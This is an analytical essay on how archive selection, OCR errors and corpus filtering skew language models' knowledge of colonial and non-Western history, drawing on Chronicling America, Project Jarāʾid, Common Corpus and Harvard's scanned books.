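Losses can build up at every step after the choice of newspaper titles. This example is from the United States, but the same steps apply to any scanned newspapers. In October and November 1910, three Black newspapers, the *Iowa State Bystander*, *Franklin's Paper the Statesman* and *The Broad Ax*, printed an article about the new National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, with a photograph of W. E. B. Du Bois. *The Broad Ax* ran it twice. All four pages are in *Chronicling America*, the Library of Congress's free newspaper database.

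Librarians had filmed most of the newspapers in that database long before it existed, and often discarded the paper copies. State institutions later won grants to scan about 100,000 pages each, and chose largely from film of good enough quality. Black newspapers are scarce in the database, especially those from before the Civil War, a shortage that began with decisions about what to collect and film.

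OCR made at least one mistake in the photograph's caption on each of the four pages. The mistakes differed even between two pages from the same reel of film. An exact search of the raw text for "W. E. B. Du Bois" would find none of the captions, although the site's own search allows for some errors.

In 2020 a Library of Congress project ran software over all 16.3 million pages to extract pictures and headlines. The software was trained on pages from the First World War period and did worse on older ones. It gave each picture a confidence score, and a 95% cut-off would have excluded Du Bois's photograph in *Franklin's Paper*. A developer who drops OCR text below some confidence level makes the same kind of choice.

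The example is also somewhat reassuring, because four copies gave Du Bois four chances of getting through the OCR errors. A story that ran only in a newspaper that was never microfilmed had no such chance.

### African newspapers and colonial files

The Center for Research Libraries, a North American consortium, put more than 400,000 pages of African newspapers online for free in 2020. *CRL Opens African News Content* (2020) lists more than 60 titles from 20 sub-Saharan countries, published between 1800 and 1922, including the *Lagos Standard* and the South African paper *Umteteli wa Bantu*. The whole release is much smaller than a single large newspaper's archive of two or three million pages.

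The Center released the pages as images only. Anyone can browse them by date, but there is no text to search, so a developer would have to run OCR before training a model on them. Simon (2019), a vice-president of the Center, listed the digital sources for historical African news on a slide: the archive that the Center built with the publisher Readex, selected titles from European libraries, and "African institutions?". The Ibadan project is one such source from an African institution, although the university controls its files.

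The recent past has gaps too. The Center for Research Libraries' *CRL Assesses Online Availability of African Newspapers* (2013) estimated that 1,300 newspapers were in circulation across Africa and found some active online presence for 484, or 37%. Meanwhile, as *Access to Print, Digitized, and Born-Digital Newspapers from Africa* reports, North American libraries had drastically cut their collecting of printed newspapers from overseas in favor of electronic access, while much of the news in poorer countries still came out on paper. More African papers are surely online by now, but a newspaper that opens a website may not post its issues from 2005.

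With government records, it often matters which government wrote them. Zaagsma (2022) explains in *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization* that newly independent African states built their national archives mainly from the paperwork of colonial administrations. A significant part of the written record of former colonies is now in Europe and North America. A scan of a colonial file on a strike gives the official's account, and the strikers may have left none of their own.

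Digitisation can bring scattered records back together. The Dutch National Archives, for example, have combined scans of records on slavery from the Netherlands, England, Guyana and Suriname. But the people who pay for scanning influence what it covers. Zaagsma discusses one critic's charge that a South African project on the struggle against apartheid pushed a one-dimensional story of repression and resistance, aimed mainly at American undergraduates.

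Scanning can also harm archives. Chamelot, Hiribarren and Rodet (2019), in *Archives, the Digital Turn, and Governance in Africa*, discuss who controls African archives once they go online. In a passage that Zaagsma quotes, they warn that slow digitisation projects take up the time of archivists who would otherwise be sorting and listing records. Unlisted archives may then be lost, so a scanning project could widen the gap it was meant to close.

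### The Arabic press

In the summer of 1910, food riots broke out in cities across the mainly Arabic-speaking provinces of the Ottoman Empire. A historian looking for local reports would not know which newspapers from Homs, Hama or Gaza to consult. Grallert (2022) uses this example in *Open Arabic Periodical Editions* to show how little historians know about the Arabic press outside Beirut and Cairo.

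Since 2012 Grallert and fellow scholars have run Project Jarāʾid, which lists every known Arabic periodical and the libraries that hold it. The 2020 version gives some of the clearest figures for any non-Western press:

| Arabic periodicals, Middle East and North Africa, 1789–1929 | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have existed | 3,232 | 100% |
| Located in a collection | 504 | 15.6% |
| At least partly digitised | 148 | 4.6% |

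Perfect OCR could therefore reach fewer than one title in twenty. Scanning every located title would roughly triple that number but still miss 84%. Some of those may survive in libraries with poor catalogues. The Lebanese National Library's periodicals sat in boxes at the port of Beirut for about forty years, starting in 1975. *Adding Every Arabic Periodical Published Before 1930 to Wikidata* (Grallert, 2025) describes moving the list to Wikidata, a public database anyone can edit, which is bringing in new information about who holds which titles.

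The British figure of about 20% is more than four times the Arabic one, though the two aren't strictly comparable. The Arabic list includes magazines and journals as well as newspapers, and a title counts as digitised even if only part of it is.

Chance played a large part in what survived. The journalist Muḥammad Kurd ʿAlī founded a monthly, *al-Muqtabas*, in Cairo in 1906 and later moved it to Damascus. He gave one copy of its second volume to a friend and another to a college in Jerusalem. The friend's copy is now at the University of Minnesota, the college's is in the library of the al-Aqṣā Mosque, and both have been scanned.

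HathiTrust, a digital library run by research institutions, opens the Minnesota copy to the public in the United States and to scholars at member institutions. Other readers, including most people in Damascus, see blank pages. The Jerusalem library also holds a Turkish newspaper from Istanbul. Cataloguers listed it under a garbled Arabic version of its title and gave Jerusalem as its place of publication. A scan with the wrong name and city is hard for a historian to find, and a developer who relied on the catalogue would give a model the wrong context.

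Grallert's volunteers have shown that a lack of money doesn't always prevent full-text publication. With no funding, they reused existing data and software to publish six journals, totalling more than six million words. The National Library of Israel has also put Arabic newspapers and journals from Palestine online, mostly from the late Ottoman period and the British Mandate. Most of the periodicals in its collection had short runs, so a rule that favoured long runs would have excluded many of them.

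### Bengal

Bengali periodicals have fared better. The Centre for Studies in Social Sciences in Calcutta began microfilming and digitising texts in 1993. According to Heidelberg University's *Periodicals and Newspapers from Bengal*, the Centre's collection covers all the major journals of colonial Bengal, as well as rare Bengali books and Assamese journals. Heidelberg is putting the texts online under an agreement with the Centre. But "major" implies a choice, and without a full list like Project Jarāʾid's, nobody can say what share of the Bengali press the collection represents.

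The colonial government's files are another source for Bengali political opinion. Officials employed Bengali translators to summarise the Indian press every week. Adam Matthew Publications' *Indian Newspaper Reports, c1868-1942* describes the reports for 1874 to 1903, which cover more than 170 newspapers, including Indian-owned papers in English. The reports are typewritten and sorted under headings such as "Foreign Politics" and "Home Administration".

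OCR software would probably read typed English far more easily than old Bengali print. A model could therefore learn what Bengali editors thought mainly from summaries the government commissioned to monitor them. Even if each summary were accurate, the set would still reflect what worried officials. This is only a risk, since there is no evidence that any developer has trained on these reports. The reports might also help to measure the gap, since a list of 170 newspapers could do for Bengal some of what Mitchell's directory did for Britain.

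### The training corpus as an archive

The people who assemble a pretraining corpus choose again from the available text. Desai and colleagues liken filtering to archival appraisal and argue that the corpus is itself an informal archive. It brings text from many places into one stable, named collection that other people cite and reuse.

Archivists traditionally document their choices. They usually record where a document came from and publish guides to their holdings, whereas the builders of most training corpora do little of either. A chatbot user who gets a doubtful claim therefore usually can't tell whether it came from a police file or a textbook, as a historian working in an archive could.

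Desai and colleagues compare four well-known corpora, three of which are only in English. One is WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Its makers selected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. This was a practical way to find readable English, but it seems unlikely to have included many Nigerian university repositories.

Choices like this also spread from one corpus to the next, so an omission in one collection can reappear in many models. Academics built BookCorpus, a collection of books, for a different kind of model. Google reused it to train BERT, and developers who built on BERT used it again. Copies kept circulating after the academics stopped distributing it.

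The argument is an analogy, and Desai and colleagues don't measure what any omission does to a model's knowledge of history. The corpora they discuss also come mostly from the web, which weakens the link to scanned newspapers, because a model might learn about the riots of 1910 from a modern article instead. But modern scholarship is selective too. Fiormonte, Ricaurte and Chaudhuri, in *Global Debates in the Digital Humanities*, quote a study that mapped 9,500 academic journals by country. On the map, Switzerland was more than three times the size of Africa.

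### Large collections outside the West

One objection to all this is that some non-Western records are plentiful and well digitised, and East Asia is the usual example. Global figures are poor, but they partly support the objection. Zaagsma reconstructed an international directory of digitised library collections that stopped growing in 2006, and sorted its entries by region:

| Region | Entries | Share |
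|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 198 | 83% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 36 | 15% |
| Africa | 3 | 1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Arab states | 0 | 0% |

The table has twelve times as many entries for Asia and the Pacific as for Africa. But the libraries reported the data themselves, and the table is twenty years old. It also counts a large national library and a small exhibition as one entry each.

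A 2016 survey by the Economist Intelligence Unit, which Google commissioned, covered 243 institutions in 22 countries. Europe and North America ranked highest overall, but China and Indonesia ranked highly for digitising archives and opening them to the public. Mexico, Peru and Thailand also had comparatively good digital access to cultural heritage. This is evidence that archives are not simply scanned in the West and unscanned elsewhere.

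A high rank doesn't show what fraction of the record people can read, though. In a 2017 survey of European institutions, which Zaagsma also reports, the average institution had digitised 22% of its collections. China could rank well and still have most of its local records only on paper. A collection's size also doesn't show whose politics it reflects. The Dutch national library has scanned newspapers from the former Dutch colonies, which gives historians of Indonesia a large searchable source, but these newspapers were part of a colonial press.

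If the choice of archives matters most, models should answer questions about Chinese politics in 1910 more accurately than questions about Syrian politics in the same year. That difference wouldn't prove the case, because there is also far more modern writing about China. A fair test would compare two places with similar coverage on today's web but very different amounts of scanned material.

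## The case that scanned archives matter little

The previous two arguments both assume that scanned pages shape what a model knows. Sceptics doubt this because they think models learn most of their history from modern writing, which is plentiful and clean, and can look up much of the rest. If they are right, a governor's garbled name would hinder historians who search the archive but make little difference to a chatbot.

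### A small share of the training text

The sceptics' simplest argument is about scale. According to *Common Corpus*, developers trained the latest publicly documented models, including DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Harvard's released books come to 242 billion. If a developer used every one of them, their share of the corpus would be:

> 242 billion / 14 trillion = 1.7%
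>
> 242 billion / 36 trillion = 0.7%

The exact share depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted Harvard's whole collection, including books still in copyright, in five ways and got totals from 248 to 311 billion tokens. Even the highest count would raise the first figure only to about 2.2%. The argument has also become stronger with time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, so Harvard's books would have been about 80% of the size of its corpus.

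Colonial newspapers would add little to a model's training text. If a developer ran OCR on the 400,000 pages of African newspapers from the Center for Research Libraries and got 10,000 tokens from each, they would yield 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of a corpus of 14 trillion. Improving the OCR on those pages could hardly change the overall performance of a model trained on that corpus.

Ordinary web text doesn't seem to fill the gap. The Common Corpus paper compared its dataset with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a big collection of web pages, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Common Corpus also contains company reports, scientific papers and computer code, so the figure doesn't measure archives alone, but it suggests that web crawls contain few of the documents that libraries release in bulk.

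The scale argument's weakness is that it measures archives against the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus contains five documents about a tax revolt in one district, and four of them are scanned newspapers. Those four are a tiny part of the corpus but 80% of what it has on the revolt. Archives may therefore still matter for rare facts, even though they are too small to account for most of what a model knows. Developers can also repeat text they value during training, so a small collection may have more influence than its size suggests.

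### Learning from historians

A better argument for the sceptics is that models can learn from historians who have already read the archives. A newspaper from 1924 might report that "the Governor returned yesterday" without naming him, because its readers knew who he was. An encyclopaedia gives his name and his dates in office, usually in text that never went through OCR. A good historian has also compared sources and thrown out rumours, which a model trained on raw newspapers would have to do itself.

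Historians can also use evidence that has never been scanned. They interview people, record oral traditions and travel to read paper files. Obasola and Usman's article about the Ibadan project is a small example. A model could learn from it about *Eleti Ofe* and its erratic dates without being trained on any of the newspaper's pages.

This argument rests on how models learn, and there is little direct evidence for it, though some evidence about what AI companies want is consistent with it. In July 2026 three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the training of its Gemini models. Their complaint, *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2026), quotes an internal document in which Google staff reported that using only public-domain books lowered scores on several benchmarks. In the United States, public-domain books are mostly more than 95 years old. But the benchmarks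 may have included few questions about, say, Ottoman provincial politics, and a model limited to old books also has fewer books to learn from.

An order from 2077AI, an AI company based in Singapore, fits the same pattern. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'*, reports that its 3,001 titles were mostly from 2020 and 2021, and came from academic publishers such as Routledge and Oxford University Press. The emailed order didn't say what the books were for, and the company did not answer questions about it. According to Washington Monthly (2026), 2077AI told a Dutch bookseller that the project covered several languages but was "currently mainly in English".

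The main reply is that historians can summarise only the sources they can find. If they don't know which newspapers covered the food riots of 1910 in Homs or Hama, they will write little about the riots, and a model trained on their books will learn little about them. A model can therefore inherit the gaps in an archive without training on any scanned pages. Even if sceptics are right that few scans enter the corpus, the selection of archives could still explain why the model knows so little.

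Language further limits the supply of secondary text. Google removed non-English pages when it built C4, a widely used collection of web text, so it would have left out a modern history of Hama in Arabic. The argument from secondary text is strongest for places that many historians have written about, especially in English.

### Looking things up

Sceptics can also point out that chatbots now search the web while answering. A model that never learned who governed New Caledonia in a given year can find a page that lists the governors. Search seems to make up for gaps in training when the missing fact is on a readable modern web page. A chatbot could also search for hundreds of possible misspellings of a name.

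Most old newspapers aren't on the web, and some that are, like the African ones, exist there only as images. A chatbot might read those images itself if it already knew which newspaper and week to look at.

A chatbot that relies on scanned text is exposed to the OCR errors that impair search and question answering. The sceptics' third argument is therefore strongest when the answer is on a modern page, and otherwise it partly supports the case for transcription.

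A chatbot also has to decide to search. If it is confident of a wrong date, it may simply give it.

### What AI companies have scanned

Harvard's books are a convenient yardstick because they are public. AI companies have privately scanned far more books and disclose little about how much of that material they use. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes Claude, because three authors sued it over copyright in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

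The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built its book collection. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, formerly of Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper, leaving page images with machine-readable text for each book, so these modern books went through text recognition too. The judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

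*Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions of Books* (Price, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic's book scanning cost tens of millions of dollars. The company's suppliers included the used-book sellers Better World Books and World of Books. Staff also discussed approaching American libraries, though it is unclear whether anything came of it.

Harvard's volumes average 231,000 to 290,000 tokens, depending on the method of counting. A million books of that length would be roughly 2% of a corpus of 14 trillion tokens, so several million could be 5 or 10%. That is an upper estimate, since many modern books are probably shorter. The judge also found that Anthropic had used two different subsets of the scanned print books to train two models, but nobody outside the company can say what fraction of the total each subset was. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet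 showing the make-up of its training data, then took it back, and the dispute over it was still unresolved when the judge ruled.

Anthropic apparently did not buy the books mainly for their facts. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the aim was to teach Claude "how to write well". The judge also stressed good writing, though he mentioned "well-curated facts" too. He thought Anthropic could have trained its models without books by spending more on other things, such as staff writers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company does not acquire rare or antiquarian books, so its purchases are unlikely to include colonial pamphlets.

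Google could be a much larger exception to the scale argument. O'Brien (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard's libraries to train AI* that Google Books has more than 20 million books. Harvard's volumes came from the same project, so their average length is a reasonable guide. At that length, 20 million books would contain 4.6 to 5.8 trillion tokens, which is about a third or more of a 14-trillion-token corpus and at least an eighth of a 36-trillion-token one.

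The publishers suing Google allege that it copied books from Google Books and other services to train early versions of Gemini. The internal documents they quote on this mostly concern Google Play Books, where publishers supply digital copies, so the documents are weak evidence about old library scans. Search Engine Journal reported that, as of July 2026, Google had not commented and no court had ruled on the claims. The publishers also say that Google's head of AI told staff in early 2023 to stop sharing information about training sources. If so, outsiders won't be able to check the figure without a court's help.

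A tracking device that a bookseller hid in a bulk order revealed Amazon's operation. 404 Media, in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where staff cut up and scan books. In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an anonymous worker described library discards, papers presented to the British Parliament, books in German and Russian, and whole pallets of books in Japanese. Amazon said only that it buys books to improve its products and services. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book led to an Amazon book scanning warehouse* noted that this statement does not mention AI.

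Amazon's staff scan each book's barcode or ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, before they scan its contents. Booksellers suspect that AI companies are working through lists of ISBNs, partly because the very large orders never included very rare books without one, according to 404 Media, as quoted by FlowingData. If they are right, this kind of scanning would miss almost everything printed under colonial rule, apart from later reprints, because ISBNs came into use around 1970. It could still include a cheap local history from the 1980s in a language that few AI developers read, and that book might be more useful to a model than a box of newspapers.

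Libraries have also made agreements with AI companies that involve old material. Microsoft and OpenAI funded the Harvard initiative that released the books. OpenAI also gave $50 million to a group of research institutions including Oxford's Bodleian Library, which is digitising rare texts, and it helps pay for scanning at the Boston Public Library. Michigan Public's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* (2025) describes the Boston material as American government documents going back to the early 1800s. The library planned to scan 5,000 of them by the end of 2025, and OpenAI has no exclusive rights to them. Boston has also scanned New England's French-language newspapers. These collections are valuable but would offer little to a Nigerian historian.

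Companies don't always wait for an agreement before collecting a library's material. In the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Harvard's team complains that some model developers scrape library websites so often that patrons get worse service. Some colonial newspapers may have entered private corpora this way, and nobody outside the companies would know.

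### Where the sceptics are right

The sceptics overstate their case if they mean that models train on almost no scanned text. Anthropic trained on scanned books, and other companies have scanned or bought books in bulk. But most of what is known about this commercial scanning concerns modern books, so it mainly adds secondary text and does little to add undigitised sources such as old newspapers stored in Ibadan.

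The claim is much more plausible for history that modern authors have covered at length. Models can learn about Indian independence or the fall of the Qing dynasty from many clean accounts, so a better scan of a 1911 newspaper would probably change few of their answers. If a model gets such a topic wrong, the modern text or the training itself is a more likely cause than the archive.

Local politics is different. If no historian has written about a tax revolt, a model can learn of it only from the original records, and a web search can find it only if someone has put those records online. Few users probably ask about such events, as sceptics might point out, but those who do are likely to include historians and people from the district, who have the most use for a correct answer.

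## What open training corpora contain and what cleaning removes

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish lists of their training text, so outsiders can't measure how much of it concerns Ottoman Syria or precolonial West Africa. A few other groups release their full corpora, which lean heavily towards Western Europe and the United States. Some common cleaning methods would increase that imbalance.

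### Languages, dates and subjects

Two open collections come with detailed counts. Harvard's contains nearly a million library books. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias put together, is about eight times as large and contains public-domain and openly licensed text. Cargnelutti and colleagues split the text of Harvard's books into chunks of up to 768 characters and used a program to assign a language to each. The *Common Corpus* paper gives token counts by the detected language of each document.

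| Language | Share of Harvard's books | Share of Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| German | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| French | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Latin | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Chinese | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Portuguese | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Both collections have several times more Latin than Chinese or Arabic by token count. Token counts are only a rough way to compare languages, but Harvard's catalogue shows a similar pattern, with 21,102 volumes in Latin, 6,086 in Chinese and 3,337 in Arabic.

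No sub-Saharan African language is among the fifty largest in Common Corpus. Basque is fiftieth with 349 million tokens, so Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic must each make up less than 0.02% of the total. Maltese has about half a million speakers but 3.6 billion tokens, more than Arabic, probably because Common Corpus includes European Union laws, which are published in Maltese.

Among the Harvard volumes with a usable date, 89% are from 1820 to 1920 and only about 2% are from 1950 or later. The collection therefore has a great deal of text from the height of European empire and very little from the decades after most colonies became independent.

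Language is only a rough guide to subject, since a French book about Algeria counts as French. Cargnelutti and colleagues also sorted Harvard's volumes by topic, and put only 0.73% of them under "World history and history of Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia, New Zealand, etc." This figure is too weak to serve as an upper limit on the share of non-Western history in the collection.

The classifier used only catalogue data, such as the title, author and year, and not the text of the books. It was trained for this category on 511 records, all with the subject tag "World history", so it may well have put a history of Burma or Dahomey somewhere else. It classified 97.8% of a 1,000-record test correctly, but only eight of those records belonged to this category. The catalogue suggests that the collection holds much more history. Only about a tenth of the volumes have a genre label, and 19,632 of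 these, or 18%, are labelled "History". That label can cover a history of anything, including railways or botany, so neither it nor the classifier shows how much of the collection concerns non-Western politics.

### Where Common Corpus gets its history

The cultural heritage section of Common Corpus, which consists of old books and newspapers, supplies 886 billion of the corpus's 1,999 billion tokens, or 44%. The sceptics' argument that scans are a tiny part of training text therefore doesn't hold for this corpus. Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes have to rely more on old material, and therefore on whatever libraries have scanned.

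| Part of the cultural heritage section | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| US newspapers | 199.3 |
| French newspapers | 110.8 |
| Latin books | 27.2 |
| New Zealand newspapers | 12.6 |
| Russian books | 1.9 |
| Arabic books | 0.3 |

Latin books outweigh Arabic ones by about ninety to one. According to the paper, the collection also has small portions of Bengali, Persian, Sanskrit and Urdu.

*Common Corpus* reports that the team took cultural heritage material only from institutions in the United States or the European Union, which made copyright easier to check. The New Zealand newspapers seem to contradict this, because the National Library of New Zealand made them available. The team may have obtained the files through an American or European host, or the statement may be imprecise. The paper names no library in Asia, Africa or Latin America as a source of books or newspapers.

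Another rule kept only works published before 1884 when no established library had vouched for their copyright status and the team couldn't identify an author. The rule also covered newspapers, since they have many authors. The Yoruba newspaper *Eko Akete*, founded in 1922, would be excluded. American newspapers printed as late as 1963 were included because the Library of Congress had already released them. European powers met in Berlin in 1884 to settle the rules for dividing up Africa, so the cut-off excludes the press of almost the whole colonial period there.

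Common Corpus includes all of Wikidata, a large source of political facts that never went through OCR, as 68 billion tokens of simple sentences in about 300 languages. The paper's example is "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". The same format can state who governed a province and when. Wikidata could also help models learn about the Arabic press, since Grallert has been adding his list of early periodicals to it. A model could learn from such an entry that a newspaper existed and where, but not what it printed.

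### One library behind several models

The skew is most extreme in language models trained only on old text. Luo and colleagues assembled 54 billion tokens for their 1913 model, TypewriterLM, and 97.7% of them come from Harvard's books. The British Library's scanned books supply another 1.7%. The rest is mostly British parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Luo and colleagues call the corpus "US- and UK-centric". It almost certainly lacks any book that Harvard's library didn't own or Google didn't scan.

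The corpus is also entirely in English. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that keeping only English discards about half of Harvard's collection. They list two other models that used the books: Talkie, a history language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and K2-V2, a modern reasoning model whose developers used the books as a source of long documents.

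Other history models were trained on an even narrower range of texts. Of the smaller models that Luo and colleagues tested, one was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 and another on Victorian British books.

The British Library, the second library in TypewriterLM's corpus, doesn't add much variety. According to its description of the scanned books, about 14 million pages have a language label, and 72% of those are in English. Among the thirty languages with the most pages, the only Asian or African one is Indonesian, with 418 pages. Many of the English books discuss Asia and Africa, but a random sample of ten titles containing "Africa" consists largely of works by explorers and missionaries, including two editions of *Missionary Travels and Researches in South Africa*.

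### Boston's newspapers

Newspapers are also moving into open corpora. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of 1,473,635 newspaper scans from the Boston Public Library, dated 1795 to 1930. A program finds the separate articles and advertisements on each scan, 56 on average, and OCR reads each one alone. This avoids the scrambled columns common in newspaper text. The program ignores any item it detects with less than 60% confidence, but this probably loses little, because the items it kept cover 89% of the average scan and most of the rest is margin.

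The team ran two kinds of OCR and released both outputs. Tesseract, the older kind, produced 14.7 billion tokens, and a small vision-language model produced 16.3 billion. Some of the extra text is real text that Tesseract missed, but the team warns that the newer model can also invent words or repeat itself. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* shows both versions of a 1910 funeral notice. Traditional OCR gave the name of the dead woman's sister-in-law as "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", while the newer text has "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". The team also kept the cost modest by running small models on eight graphics processors. It estimated that producing the same amount of text with a leading commercial model would have cost $250,000 to $800,000.

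The newspapers all come from Massachusetts towns such as Worcester, Salem and New Bedford, and are mostly in English, with some in Yiddish, German, Swedish and French. Massachusetts now has usable text for almost four times as many pages as the Center for Research Libraries released for twenty African countries, and the African pages were released only as images.

### What clean-up deletes

Cleaning a corpus can remove information. Harvard's first clean-up covered only five languages, but the 2026 version that Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe covers about 250. It labels most of the doubtful material instead of deleting it, so that users can decide what to keep, but its rule for deleting page numbers could be a problem for historians.

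The program deletes a line if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is among the first or last five lines on the page.
- It has at most eight characters.
- It contains a digit, and no more than one character that isn't a digit.

A later step deletes any "sentence", anywhere on the page, that consists only of a short number. The program removed 434 million numbers, typically about one a page, and together the rules work well for ordinary prose. But a chronicle that prints each year on its own line would probably lose its years, and so would a table of governors if the OCR software had put each date on a separate line.

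Lowry-Duda and colleagues found this kind of damage in a book of multiplication tables, where the program removed 8.7 numbers a page. About 13,000 books lost at least three numbers a page. The researchers don't report any damaged chronicles. The original text is still available, so a developer could avoid the problem by checking books that lost many numbers.

The new clean-up also works unevenly across scripts. It removed an average of 347 running heads and footers from each English book and 7.9 from each Chinese one. Publishers' layouts may explain some of the difference, but the method was also less accurate in samples of languages written vertically. Chinese books may therefore keep more stray lines in the middle of sentences, which could lower their scores if a developer later filters the text for quality.

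Developers also usually delete passages that closely match others, partly because repetition wastes training time. Lowry-Duda and colleagues instead labeled them, and found that 73 million paragraphs, about 5% of the total, nearly duplicate another paragraph. They marked one paragraph in each matching group as the representative, choosing it by the alphabetical order of the volumes' barcodes, regardless of how well OCR read it.

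If a developer keeps only one representative copy of each text, names lose the protection that repetition gives against OCR errors. A surname like "Fellowes" would almost certainly survive in at least one of ten copies, but would probably be garbled in any given copy. Removing duplicates matters less for an event that only one newspaper reported, because there were no other copies to remove.

### From a low score to a missing page

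Quality filters remove much more text than tidying does. Pleias built OCRoscope to score text quality by running a language detector on overlapping groups of seven words. A document's score is the share of groups whose detected language matches that of the whole document.

The *Common Corpus* paper applies OCRoscope to a French newspaper report from January 1793 about politics in Sweden. The tool correctly identified the whole passage as French, but 41% of the groups did not match, so the passage scored 59%. France's national library estimated that 85% of the words in the document were correct. A developer who required at least 80% would keep the page based on the library's estimate but discard it based on OCRoscope's score.

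One group the detector couldn't recognise was "n k M p v riote Thorild". Thorild was the man whose arrest had caused unrest in Stockholm, and OCR had spelled his name correctly. Dropping the page because of the damaged words would also remove his name.

The result is less predictable for languages outside the 80 or so that the detector covers. Given a perfectly transcribed page in one of them, the detector might label the page as one language it does know and the groups as several others. In a hypothetical case where only 30% of the groups matched the page's label, the flawless page would score half as much as the damaged French one. The score can therefore be misleading for the languages that have the least text to spare. The paper suggests using the tool to decide which texts need correction, review or "outright exclusion".

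Confidence scores can also penalise correctly read words that aren't in dictionaries, a problem the British Library warns about in its own scanned books. Those books include the *Précis of Information concerning the Zulu Country*, which the British army's intelligence branch prepared. A page listing Zulu chiefs would probably score worse than a page about the weather, even if OCR had read both perfectly.

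Luo and colleagues kept only British Library pages that scored above 80 out of 100. The average English page scored about 73, and even in the 1890s, the best decade, the average across all languages was 76. The roughly 10 million English pages would hold 3 billion tokens at 300 tokens each, which is less than half the per-page average for Harvard's books. Luo and colleagues ended up with 0.9 billion, so the cut-off probably removed most of the text, though other cleaning steps also played a part.

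Their cut-off of 92 for Harvard's books applied to two scores, apparently Google's own and OCRoscope's, so a book stayed only if both scores met it. The two scores differ by about 10 points on average for both eighteenth- and twentieth-century books, and Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

Filters that use a language model to judge text have their own bias, and here the numbers allow an estimate of its size. Lowry-Duda and colleagues had a small Chinese model, Qwen3-0.6B, read all 1.4 billion paragraphs in Harvard's collection. For each one they added up the model's surprise at every token and divided by the paragraph's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text:

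bits per byte = Σ −log₂ *p*(token) / number of bytes

A low value means the model predicted the paragraph well. The table compares languages whose punctuation resembles that of English with the 112 that the researchers handled separately because their punctuation differs.

| Group | Paragraphs | Median | Value that a quarter of paragraphs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation like English | 1,380 million | 1.51 | 2.03 |
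| Other languages | 14 million | 2.08 | 2.82 |
| All | 1,394 million | 1.51 | 2.03 |

If a developer dropped the most surprising quarter of the collection, everything above 2.03, that would remove about a quarter of the paragraphs in the first group and more than half of those in the second, because the second group's median is above 2.03. The developer might not notice, since the second group is only 1% of the paragraphs.

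Lowry-Duda and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because Qwen was trained on less text in these languages, or because OCR was less accurate on them. In the first case, the filter would be discarding good text. The researchers warn against a single cut-off for the whole collection and propose comparing each paragraph with others in the same book. This would avoid penalising a whole language, though it wouldn't protect an unusual passage within a book.

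A filter can also reduce a text's influence without deleting it. Pleias trained its smaller model on a filtered half of Common Corpus. It trained its larger model on the whole corpus once and on the filtered half three more times, so each passing page was used four times and each failing page once. A rare fact on a failing page would still have some influence, but less than the same fact on a passing page.

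Pleias also filtered its public-domain material for harmful text, using a classifier it built because old books and newspapers contain a lot of racist language. This is understandable, but offensive sources are often important ones for colonial politics. A settler newspaper's abusive account of an uprising might be the only one that survives, while an official dispatch could describe similar killings politely enough to pass the filter. The paper doesn't measure whether this happened.

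There are still good reasons to filter. The *Common Corpus* paper cites a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, who found that less than half the text in many multilingual datasets was usable and that fifteen sources contained no usable text. Keeping everything would fill the datasets for the smallest languages with unusable text. How much such noise harms a model is a separate question, which the makers of talkie tested by experiment.

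Some pages stay in the corpus because a model rewrites them. Pleias trained a model to correct OCR errors, and acknowledges that on badly damaged text it can behave like "a synthetic rewriting tool". Some of the wording in those passages then comes from the model instead of the original page.

### Half a billion tokens of Nigerian Pidgin

Errors can also make a corpus look more diverse than it is. In Harvard's books, the language detector labeled 539 million tokens as Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language that millions of Nigerians speak. That is about two-thirds as much text as the collection has in Arabic, and it would fill about 2,300 volumes of average length. So many volumes would be very surprising for a mainly spoken language in a collection dominated by books from before 1920.

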